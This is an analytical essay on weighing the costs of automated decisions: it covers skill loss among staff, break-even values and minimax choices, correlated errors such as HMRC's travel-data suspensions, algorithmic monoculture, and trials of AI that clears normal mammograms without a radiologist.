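Caseworkers learn from outcomes too, and a machine that takes over most of the work changes which cases they practise on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues, on colonoscopy. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

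The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment. But the study didn't assign examinations at random, so a change in the patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain some of the drop, particularly if doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

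A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
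| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate, but not a smaller one. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker because some of them did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and the group had on average about 17 more months of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, reported that training with AI improved trainees' later work.

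The two larger studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. A benefits office would be more like the Polish case, since its caseworkers would work alongside the machine every day. But the doctors in both studies kept examining whole patients, whereas caseworkers with a referral band would stop seeing ordinary claims.

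If the share of bad claims that caseworkers catch fell by the same proportion as detection did in Poland, it would drop from 90% to about 71%, and they would miss about 54 more of the 287 bad claims in the band. That would cost 54,000 a month, more than a third of what the band saves. The random audit would give them some ordinary claims to read, but this may not be enough to keep them in practice. The Polish doctors were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those examinations.

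## Uncertain costs, simultaneous failures and irreversible decisions

The office can't know in advance how much skill its caseworkers will lose, and several of its other inputs are guesses too. Break-even values, like the earlier one for a wrongful refusal, show how far off a guess can be before a different arrangement has a lower expected cost.

### Break-even values

HM Treasury's guidance *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls a break-even value a switching value. Its example is an imaginary project that costs £2 million up front and has a net benefit of about £582,000 over five years. If equipment cost 40% more than forecast, the net benefit would still be £432,000. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to reduce the net benefit to zero, but a 29% rise in the upfront cost would be enough. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the upfront cost first.

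In the claims example, let *M* again be the cost of a miss. Having caseworkers decide everything costs 50*M* + 276,000 a month, and independent review of the machine's refusals costs 140*M* + 18,640. Review is cheaper as long as *M* is below about 2,860, which is nearly three times the office's figure of 1,000.

This break-even value applies only to those two arrangements. If the office uses the referral band, the machine should keep deciding the 9,000 safest claims unless a miss costs more than about 6,200.

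Testing one input at a time can also make a choice look more robust than it is. Reviewing refusals remains cheaper than human alone if a miss costs 2,000 or if the price of a review falls to 10, but not if both happen. Human alone then costs 276,000, compared with 290,840 for reviewing refusals.

### Choosing when the cost is unknown

Suppose the machine gives only a yes or no, so the office can't use the referral band. The office believes a miss costs either 1,000 or 4,500.

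| Arrangement | Total if a miss costs 1,000 | Total if a miss costs 4,500 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of refusals | 158,640 | 648,640 | 147,640 |
| Human alone | 326,000 | 501,000 | 167,360 |

If both values are equally likely, reviewing refusals has the lower average cost, at 403,640 compared with 413,500. If the office could learn the true value before choosing, the average would fall to 329,820. A study that revealed the true value would therefore be worth up to 73,820 for each month the decision lasts. If the two possible values were 1,000 and 2,500, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because reviewing refusals would be cheaper either way.

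The office may have no credible basis for assigning probabilities to the two values. Manski (2026) describes two common criteria for this situation in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. *Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. When the outcomes are costs, this becomes minimax. The office would then choose human alone, which never costs more than 501,000. *Minimax regret* means comparing each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight and choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Under this criterion, the office would choose reviewing refusals.

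Minimax makes sense for an office that a bad enough month would ruin, but it considers only the worst case. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 objection that someone using minimax might ignore even extensive information. In the example, a study can't bring the worst case below 501,000, so the office would pay nothing for it, even though it could save 167,360 a month. Savage suggested minimax regret instead, but Sadler notes that Parmigiani later found the same flaw in it.

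Another odd feature of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on options nobody takes. Suppose the office also considers reviewing only the machine's approvals, which costs 419,360 if a miss costs 1,000 and 454,360 if it costs 4,500. Adding this option raises the largest regret for reviewing refusals to 194,280 but leaves the figure for human alone at 167,360, so the office would switch to human alone even though it also rejects the new option.

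Manski shows that minimax regret favours dividing cases between two options when a planner can do so. With the two arrangements in the table, the office would have caseworkers decide about 47% of claims and use the review of refusals for the rest, which reduces the largest regret to about 78,400. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of information by how much it reduces the largest regret, without using probabilities. But if the office divides claims at random, two people with identical claims may get different treatment.

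An institution can also set a hard limit, such as a maximum of 100 misses a month. A legislature can debate such a limit without agreeing on what a miss costs. In the claims example, this limit would rule out reviewing refusals, which leads to 140 misses. The cheapest arrangement within the limit is to use the machine alone, which costs 93,360 more and wrongly refuses 380 people instead of about eight. The office would pay 2,334 for each miss it avoided, and most of the harm would fall on valid claimants. It would also struggle to show that it met the limit, because the monthly audit of 300 payments described earlier can't distinguish 20 misses from 270.

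### Many errors at once

Manski points out that all these criteria consider only the possibilities the decision-maker has thought to list. A software fault is easy to leave out. Suppose once in 100 months, a fault makes the machine refuse half of all valid claims. That month has 4,750 wrongful refusals and costs 2 million, compared with the usual 252,000. Spread over 100 months, the extra cost is only about 17,500 a month, so machine alone still looks much cheaper than human alone.

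If the machine's ordinary errors are independent, it will usually make between about 340 and 420 wrongful refusals a month. Human errors are often scattered in a similar way. If 20 caseworkers share the claims equally and one misreads a rule and refuses half the valid claims they handle, about 240 people are wrongly refused.

When the capacity for repair is limited, 4,750 errors in one month do more harm than the same number spread over several years, so the office needs to know more than the average. Suppose everyone whom the machine wrongly refuses appeals, and the office can correct 500 refusals a month. An extra 4,370 errors spread over 100 months would add about 44 a month, which the office could handle. If they all came in one month, the backlog would take about three years to clear, and claimants would wait a total of about 77,000 extra months. At the earlier delay cost of 5 per working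 day, this would add 7.7 million. Averaged over 100 months, machine alone would then cost about 347,000 a month, more than the 326,000 for human alone.

Staff who follow the same faulty process can all make the same mistake. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes such a case at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which used flight records to find Child Benefit claimants who might have moved abroad. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who were still working in Britain. HMRC dropped this check from the wider rollout in August 2025 because it had to use temporary staff, who couldn't do it.

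By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed 59% of them as eligible, though a few of those may not have been, because it had begun accepting confirmation by telephone. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Irish Republic could appear never to have returned. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, had decided on the suspensions. Having a person decide each case didn't make the errors independent, because everyone relied on the same travel data.

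HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £4,300 for each eligible claimant it suspended, so it may have been better than doing nothing. A fairer comparison is with the same rollout including the payroll check, which could have spared more than 5,000 people a suspension.

The speed at which HMRC opened enquiries made the damage worse. HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, but it opened more than 10,000 enquiries in the three weeks from 13 October. When it restarted in March 2026, it limited itself to 50 new cases a week. A shared cause can also make errors easier to repair. After bringing back a simpler payroll check, HMRC had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

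### Many institutions using one model

When several institutions use the same model, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*, a fault in it can affect all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can do harm even without such a fault. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. If they share a ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes, whereas a ranking of its own would give it a fresh assessment. Each firm may do better by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, yet the two hires together can be worse than if both firms had used their own.

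Monoculture may also lead every institution to reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers using online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications for their chance of being rejected from all of them to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

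The study measures similar outcomes rather than shared errors, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent invented applications to 108 large American companies. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, which removed one reason for employers to agree.

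Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many people are left without work if the number of jobs is fixed. This is a good answer for hiring, but it is weaker for benefits because a benefits office can pay every valid claim. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when everyone above a fixed score gets through, people have a better chance if institutions use different algorithms.

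Suppose 10,000 people each have valid claims at three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 4% of its claims. The agencies make 1,200 wrongful refusals in total, whether or not they share a model. If their errors are independent, probably no more than one person loses all three benefits. If they share a model that makes the same errors at all three agencies, 400 people lose all three. The average cost is the same in both cases only if losing three benefits is exactly three times as bad as losing one.

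Buying from different vendors may not help if they train on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while the results for sharing a base model were mixed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains that if a rare group of qualified people is missing from the shared data, every model may reject them, and retraining on the same data can't fix this. For a group that makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records.

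Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single model could combine the information from many separate ones, and in their simulations such a model led to slightly better hires than separate models did. They doubt whether the approach is practical, since someone would have to collect all the data that the separate institutions use.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Suppose the office is considering closing its caseworker team and using the machine alone for two years. If the machine performs as it did in tests, this saves 74,000 a month compared with using caseworkers alone. But there is a 20% chance that the machine does much worse on new claims and costs 200,000 a month more than the caseworkers would. The average saving is 19,200 a month, or about 461,000 over two years, so closing the team looks worthwhile.

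The office could instead run the machine in the background for three months, with caseworkers still deciding every claim, and close the team only if the machine works. It would give up three months of savings but save about 1,243,000 on average. The difference of about 782,000 is the *option value* of waiting. If the office could rehire the team immediately and for free, it would do better to start using the machine now and switch back if necessary. Waiting is worthwhile here because closing the team is hard to reverse and the trial would help show whether the machine works.

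Decisions on individual claims also differ in how easily the office can reverse them. HMRC's first rollout stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, while the second gave families a month to prove they were eligible. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117. If the mix of eligible and ineligible claimants is the same as before, the extra month would cost at most about £75 per eligible family, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a sudden loss of income is worth more than that to that family.

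A right to appeal gives people a second chance only if they use it. The private American insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, people appealed 11.5% of denials. The insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 9% of all denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports reversal rates of 43% to 67% across three insurance markets. As with the Michigan appeals, these rates don't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

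If the same share of wrongly refused benefit claimants appealed and all of them won, the office would correct 44 of the machine's 380 wrongful refusals and leave 336 in place. If a caseworker reviewed every refusal, claimants would get a second decision without having to appeal. Even a successful appeal leaves the rule behind the decision intact, as with Robodebt's income averaging, unless the institution looks for similar cases.

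### Adding these risks to the model

Defenders of expected-cost models can reply that these problems are no reason to abandon the models, because the office can extend them. It can assign probabilities to uncertain inputs, give more weight to errors that occur together, and include the value of waiting and the share of people who appeal. This is mathematically correct, and some of the additions are easy to make. The office can calculate break-even values without new data, and it already knows how many people appeal.

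Rare faults are much harder to include. With the backlog, one fault in the example costs about 9.5 million, so machine alone is cheaper than human alone only if faults happen less than about once every 128 months. An office with no faults in 100 months still couldn't rule out a rate of 3% a month, and it would probably have replaced the software during that time. The office would also need to estimate how often all its caseworkers make the same mistake.

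Limiting the damage from a fault can be easier than estimating its probability. The machine normally refuses about 39 claims a day. If it stopped after 80 refusals in a day and alerted staff, the fault would cause about 74 wrongful refusals instead of 4,750. Even one such fault a year would add less than 2,500 a month to the average cost, not counting the cost of holding claims while staff fixed the fault. The limit wouldn't catch a fault that changed which people the machine refused but not how many.

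## Clearing normal mammograms without a radiologist

Breast screening programmes now face a choice much like the benefits office's. They X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred of the mammograms shows cancer. AI could report the least suspicious exams as normal without any radiologist reading them. Here, to "act" is to call a woman back for more tests, so a miss is a cancer that nobody follows up, and a false alarm is a healthy woman called back.

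### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Germany, where the two work independently and an exam goes to a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious. If the suspicion remains, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. About 85% of the women recalled turn out not to have cancer.

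An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. A programme learns about many of the cancers it missed only when they appear as interval cancers, so it may need two or three years to count them.

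AI can take over one of the two readings, or it can sort exams so that low-risk ones get one reading and the rest get two. In both cases a radiologist still reads every exam, so the number of radiologist readings can't fall by more than half. It can fall further if AI clears some exams without a radiologist. This amounts to setting the lower edge of a referral band, where AI clears the exams below the edge and radiologists read all those above it.

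Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tested the idea on 2,652 exams that radiologists had already read. A cautious cut-off would have reduced reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers, while a higher one would have reduced reading by 47% and missed 7%. About a quarter of the exams showed cancer, far more than in screening. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a later retrospective study from Norway in which AI sorting could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

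*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million exams. When AI sorted the exams, detection stayed about the same, recalls fell by 11% and first readings fell by 44% to 70%. When AI replaced a reader, the effect on recalls varied, and arbitration between the AI and the remaining radiologist could offset some of the saved work. Eleven of the 13 studies weren't randomised trials or prospective evaluations, so most of these results describe what would have happened if radiologists had behaved exactly as before.

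### Readings avoided for each missed cancer

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated the choice of a risk-score cut-off on 114,229 mammograms from one American centre. Mirai, an open-source model, scored each exam. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 864 cases, or 0.76%. The radiologists had recalled 716 of these women and missed the other 148. They had also recalled 9,176 women without cancer.

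With a cut-off of 0.05, the AI would clear 41,127 exams, including 49 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 19 of those cancers, so clearing these exams would lose the 30 that radiologists had caught. With a cut-off of 0.20, it would clear 85,220 exams and lose 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. The higher cut-off would avoid 44,093 more readings and 3,359 more false recalls, but miss 111 more cancers. That is about 397 readings and 30 false recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed.

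This average hides a steep change along the way. The table breaks the range into smaller steps and adds the steps on either side.

| Change in cut-off | Readings avoided | False recalls avoided | Additional cancers missed | Readings avoided per cancer | False recalls avoided per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no clearing to 0.05 | 41,127 | 2,444 | 30 | 1,371 | 81 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 1,665 | 45 | 507 | 37 |
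| 0.10 to 0.15 | 12,849 | 972 | 38 | 338 | 26 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 8,444 | 722 | 28 | 302 | 26 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 10,859 | 1,019 | 64 | 170 | 16 |

To choose a cut-off, a programme has to compare these savings with the cost of a missed cancer. Take invented costs of 10 for a reading and 200 for a false recall. The first step then saves about 30,000 for each cancer missed, the second about 12,500 and the third about 8,500. A programme that put the cost of a missed cancer at 20,000 would stop at 0.05, and one that put it at 10,000 would stop at 0.10. With these costs, more than half of the saving comes from avoiding false recalls, so a programme that counted only radiologists' time would clear too few exams.

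### What the "optimal" cut-off implies

Bernstein and colleagues describe 0.20 as mathematically optimal because it maximises Youden's index, a common measure of a test's performance. The index is

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that the AI passes to radiologists, and specificity is the share of cancer-free exams that it clears. Clearing one more exam lowers sensitivity by 1/864 if the patient has cancer and raises specificity by 1/113,365 if not. The changes cancel out when the AI clears about 131 (113,365/864) cancer-free exams for each exam with cancer.

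Youden's index therefore treats one missed cancer as equal to about 131 needless readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that speed, the cut-off equates finding one cancer with a little over two hours of a radiologist's time.

The figure of 131 comes from the base rate, not from the harm of a late diagnosis. If cancer were half as common, the same index would equate a missed cancer with about 260 readings. Putting 131 into the action threshold formula gives 1/132, or 0.76%, which is the base rate. (Mirai's scores are not calibrated probabilities in this population, since only about 0.6% of the exams that scored close to 0.20 had cancer.) The index also leaves out false recalls and counts cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway at full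 weight.

Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that programmes use expected utility to judge AI that clears exams. Bernstein and colleagues object that the necessary values are hard to define and may be hard to justify. This is a fair criticism of any particular value, but using Youden's index doesn't avoid it. Bernstein and colleagues' other cut-off, 0.05, also implies a value. Raising it to 0.06 would avoid 6,007 readings and 438 false recalls but miss 10 more cancers, so stopping at 0.05 implies that missing one cancer is worse than about 600 readings and 44 false recalls together.

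Few researchers have started from a stated value when choosing a cut-off. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, most cut-offs were vendors' defaults or came from earlier data. In a Swedish simulation, researchers chose a cut-off that would clear about half of the 14,772 exams. Detection would have fallen from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women, so the programme would have missed about six more cancers, or one for every 1,200 exams cleared.

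### Better reading of the remaining exams

Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.05 because they assumed that radiologists would read the remaining exams better. With fewer exams to read and a higher proportion of cancers among them, radiologists might notice some cancers that they would otherwise miss. In the main scenario, they catch 30% of those cancers.

With a cut-off of 0.05, the exams left for radiologists to read include 129 cancers they originally missed. If they caught 30% of these, they would find about 39, more than the 30 lost by clearing exams. Bernstein and colleagues count this as no additional missed cancers. With a cut-off of 0.20, the remaining exams include only 66 such cancers. Catching 30% of them would reduce the loss from 141 to 121. Even if radiologists caught all 66, the programme would miss 75 more cancers than before.

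The assumption therefore makes the higher cut-off look worse by comparison, raising the difference between the two cut-offs from 111 cancers to about 130. This is because a higher cut-off leaves fewer overlooked cancers for radiologists to find. But the improvement might be greater at the higher cut-off, where cancers make up a larger share of the remaining exams.

Bernstein and colleagues say the 30% is only illustrative. Radiologists would have to catch at least 23% of the cancers they now overlook for the 0.05 cut-off to cause no net loss. Bernstein and colleagues call for an experiment in which radiologists read the same exams with and without AI clearing. The experiment would also need to measure false recalls, since radiologists who expect more cancer may recall more healthy women.

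### A trial of clearing exams

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results of AITIC, a Spanish trial that tested the whole arrangement on real screening exams. Between March 2022 and January 2024, the programme applied two strategies in parallel to exams from 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI alone cleared the low-risk exams, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

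The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading. It also recalled 14.8% more women (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%).

The trial tested whether the AI strategy was *noninferior*, meaning not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance. According to the trial's abstract, the recall rate "was not noninferior". AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the opposite, that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but was still noninferior. The abstract is the better source for the trial's own results.

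The AI strategy can fail that test without being worse overall. For every 1,000 women, it recalled about seven more, of whom about one had cancer. If workload means the number of readings, it also avoided about 1,270 out of 2,000. Even if we ignore the benefit of finding the extra cancer, each of the six extra false recalls would have to count for more than about 210 readings to outweigh the readings avoided.

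With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, detection and recall stayed stable while workload fell by 65.5%. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports 17,333 digital mammography exams and 13,968 tomosynthesis exams in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*.

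The trial can't show how much of the effect came from clearing exams and how much from giving radiologists AI support on the rest. Radiologists who read every exam with AI support might have found even more cancers. The rise in recalls also casts doubt on the reduction in false recalls in Bernstein and colleagues' simulation, which assumed that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before.

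AITIC put each woman's exam through both strategies, so differences between groups of women don't affect the comparison of the cancers each strategy found. Cancers that both strategies missed don't show up immediately, because neither strategy would recall those women. These cancers don't affect the difference of one per 1,000, but nobody can calculate what share of all cancers either strategy found without counting them.

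Follow-up can reveal some of the missing cases as interval cancers. But an interval cancer that both strategies missed doesn't help researchers tell which strategy would leave women better off. When only one strategy found a cancer, the woman could still be treated, so researchers can't observe what would have happened if she had been sent home. To compare interval cancers properly, they have to assign different women to different strategies.

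### Studies in which a radiologist read every exam

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read each high-risk one. This reduced readings by 44%, close to the 50% maximum possible when a radiologist still reads every exam.

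| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. This met the trial's test for noninferiority, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. A programme that treats every missed cancer as being as harmful as an aggressive interval cancer will therefore overstate the harm of clearing exams.

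De Vries and colleagues' GEMINI study compared 17 ways of using AI on exams from 10,889 women in Aberdeen, all of whom had ordinary double reading. When the AI flagged an exam but the radiologists had not recalled the woman, staff reviewed the exam again. They reviewed 1,345 exams, recalled 55 women and found 11 additional cancers. De Vries and colleagues then simulated arrangements in which the AI also served as the second reader for some exams.

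Their main arrangement combined the additional reviews with using AI as the second reader when it agreed with the first reader that an exam was normal. Detection rose by 10.4% and recalls stayed about the same. Readings fell by 31% if one person settled each disagreement, or by 19% if three people did. The AI also couldn't read about 10% of the exams otherwise available to it. With those included, readings would fall by about 28%, even with one person settling each disagreement.

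Three other arrangements would find one or two fewer cancers but reduce readings by 33% to 36%. Compared with the main arrangement, they would avoid roughly 400 to 1,100 more readings and 10 to 24 more recalls. De Vries and colleagues suggest that each site choose according to its priorities, which means deciding how many avoided readings and recalls justify missing a cancer.

### Cancers among the exams that AI would clear

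PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Its AI tagged 262,055 exams (56.7%) as normal, but radiologists still double-read them and found 45 cancers. Clearing these exams without a radiologist would have missed about one cancer per 5,800 exams and avoided 67 false recalls for each one missed. Radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged as normal. At that speed, finding each of these cancers took about 11,600 readings and 126 hours.

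This exchange rate is far better than in Bernstein and colleagues' simulation, where even the more cautious of the two cut-offs missed one cancer for every 1,371 exams. The studies used different AI systems and different populations, so a programme can't assume that another's exchange rate will apply to it.

The number 45 may also be too low. Among exams tagged as normal, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 exams when at least one of the two readers used the AI-supported viewer, and one in about 4,300 when neither did. The lower rate could partly reflect cancers that radiologists overlooked because the "normal" tag made them less careful, as wrong AI ratings did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. But the difference has only borderline statistical significance, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two sets of exams may not be comparable. The 45 also leaves out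 cancers that everyone missed.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Compared with double reading alone, detection with AI would still have been 16.7% higher (they observed 17.6%), and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

The AI made up for the lost cancers with a separate feature called a safety net. When a radiologist judged an exam normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings. A programme short of radiologists would therefore find many more cancers by having them check warnings than read exams tagged as normal.

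These comparisons depend on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for exams tagged as normal and then switched to other software, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They don't yet have data on interval cancers.

### Certification in Europe

On 2 September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company that supplied PRAIM's AI, announced that its product had European certification to report screening exams as normal without a radiologist's review. Vara (2026) describes the product as the first breast AI certified anywhere to do this. At least one radiologist must read every exam that the AI doesn't clear. The certificate doesn't require any programme to use the AI this way, and Vara expects adoption to follow national guidelines.

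The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that PRAIM, the main published study behind the certification, tested AI-supported double reading. The scenario without human reading was calculated afterwards. Vara's chief technology officer co-authored the study. An independent body, which Vara has not named, assessed the product.

For PRAIM, the developers set the cut-off on older German exams so that the AI would tag about 60% as normal. Vara's announcement doesn't give a cut-off for clearing exams without a radiologist. According to the announcement, a monitoring system called ATMON sets one for each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. In a separate post, Vara says ATMON also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If these measures move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every exam at that site.

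In Aberdeen, the vendor recommended recalibrating the AI before GEMINI began, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals, so they used cut-offs from an earlier study at the same site. The AI then recommended recall for 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study, possibly because the mammography machines' software had changed. Daily monitoring could detect a shift like this quickly.

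A rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, found about 160 cancers and would have cleared nearly 14,000 exams. At a rate of one missed cancer per 4,300 cleared exams, the AI would miss about three a year. If it became twice as likely to miss a cancer, the site would find about 157 instead of 160, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

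Random checks would also need to be very large, because radiologists would have to read about 86,000 cleared exams to find 20 cancers. A national programme could spread that work over many sites, but one site could not do it. Without these checks, the programme has to wait for interval cancers and compare them with the AI's past decisions.

### Britain and the United States

Britain is testing a less radical change, in which at least one radiologist will still read every exam (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026). The EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the results are good, some exams may later need only one radiologist instead of two.

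The EDITH trial will randomise whole clinic days instead of individual women, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. The researchers will compare the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) of two readers with the cost of using AI as the second reader or to sort exams. They also plan to develop a way to monitor AI during a national rollout. EDITH could supply several of the costs that an expected-cost model needs, but it won't show what happens when no radiologist reads an exam.

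In the United States, one radiologist typically reads each mammogram, so a machine that cleared an exam alone would save one reading, compared with two in a European programme. But the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' data recalled 8.7% of women, about twice the rate in Aberdeen, so an American programme may have more false recalls to avoid.

Bernstein and colleagues write that clearing exams without a radiologist would require significant changes to policy and regulation. They suggest that the programme could first test the AI on local data and measure how much better radiologists read the remaining exams, and a regulator could then set the cut-off where the total number of missed cancers doesn't rise. Outside mammography, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI called IDx-DR in 2018 to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting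 the result.

### Objections from radiologists and patients

Radiologists' organisations have supported AI mainly as an aid. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing in *ESR Essentials* for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend that radiologists be free to overrule it. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided programmes monitor the results closely. They were cautious mainly because long-term outcomes were lacking. Two years of follow-up have since become available from MASAI, but only for a system in which a radiologist read every exam.

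In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies published by the end of 2025. They concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for sorting exams, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. AI's accuracy varied so much between studies that they recommended testing it locally before use. AITIC is newer evidence that a screening programme can let AI clear exams alone and still find more cancers. But it was a single trial in one region, so it doesn't remove the reason for local testing.

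Jessie Gommers, first author of the MASAI results, said the study did not support replacing healthcare professionals because its system still needed at least one radiologist per exam. That is correct, but the trial isn't evidence against letting AI clear exams alone either, because it never tested this.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Even in AITIC, radiologists had more than a third of their original workload, and a programme also needs doctors to examine the women it recalls. A programme that had already reduced its staff would have trouble returning to full reading if the AI failed, as ATMON requires when its limits are crossed.

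Patients' objections are partly about who is responsible for reading the mammogram. According to Sossavi and colleagues, public acceptance of AI in screening depends on oversight, fairness and demonstrable benefit. In Aberdeen, only 93 of 17,421 women opted out, but GEMINI's designers had followed women's and radiologists' preference for AI that supports human decisions, so the figure doesn't show how many women would accept a result that no radiologist had checked.

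A programme could let women ask for a human reading. If 5% did so, radiologists would still have to do only about 5% of the readings the programme had hoped to avoid. Bernstein and colleagues didn't analyse results by age or breast density, so fairness needs separate evidence. An acceptable average miss rate could hide a much higher one among women with dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. A programme could set a separate cut-off for these women once it had enough data.

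### Costs the studies left out

These studies counted readings, recalls and cancers, which an expected-cost model needs, but none assigned a cost to a missed cancer or a false recall. They also measured radiologists' workload but not the cost of buying and monitoring the AI.

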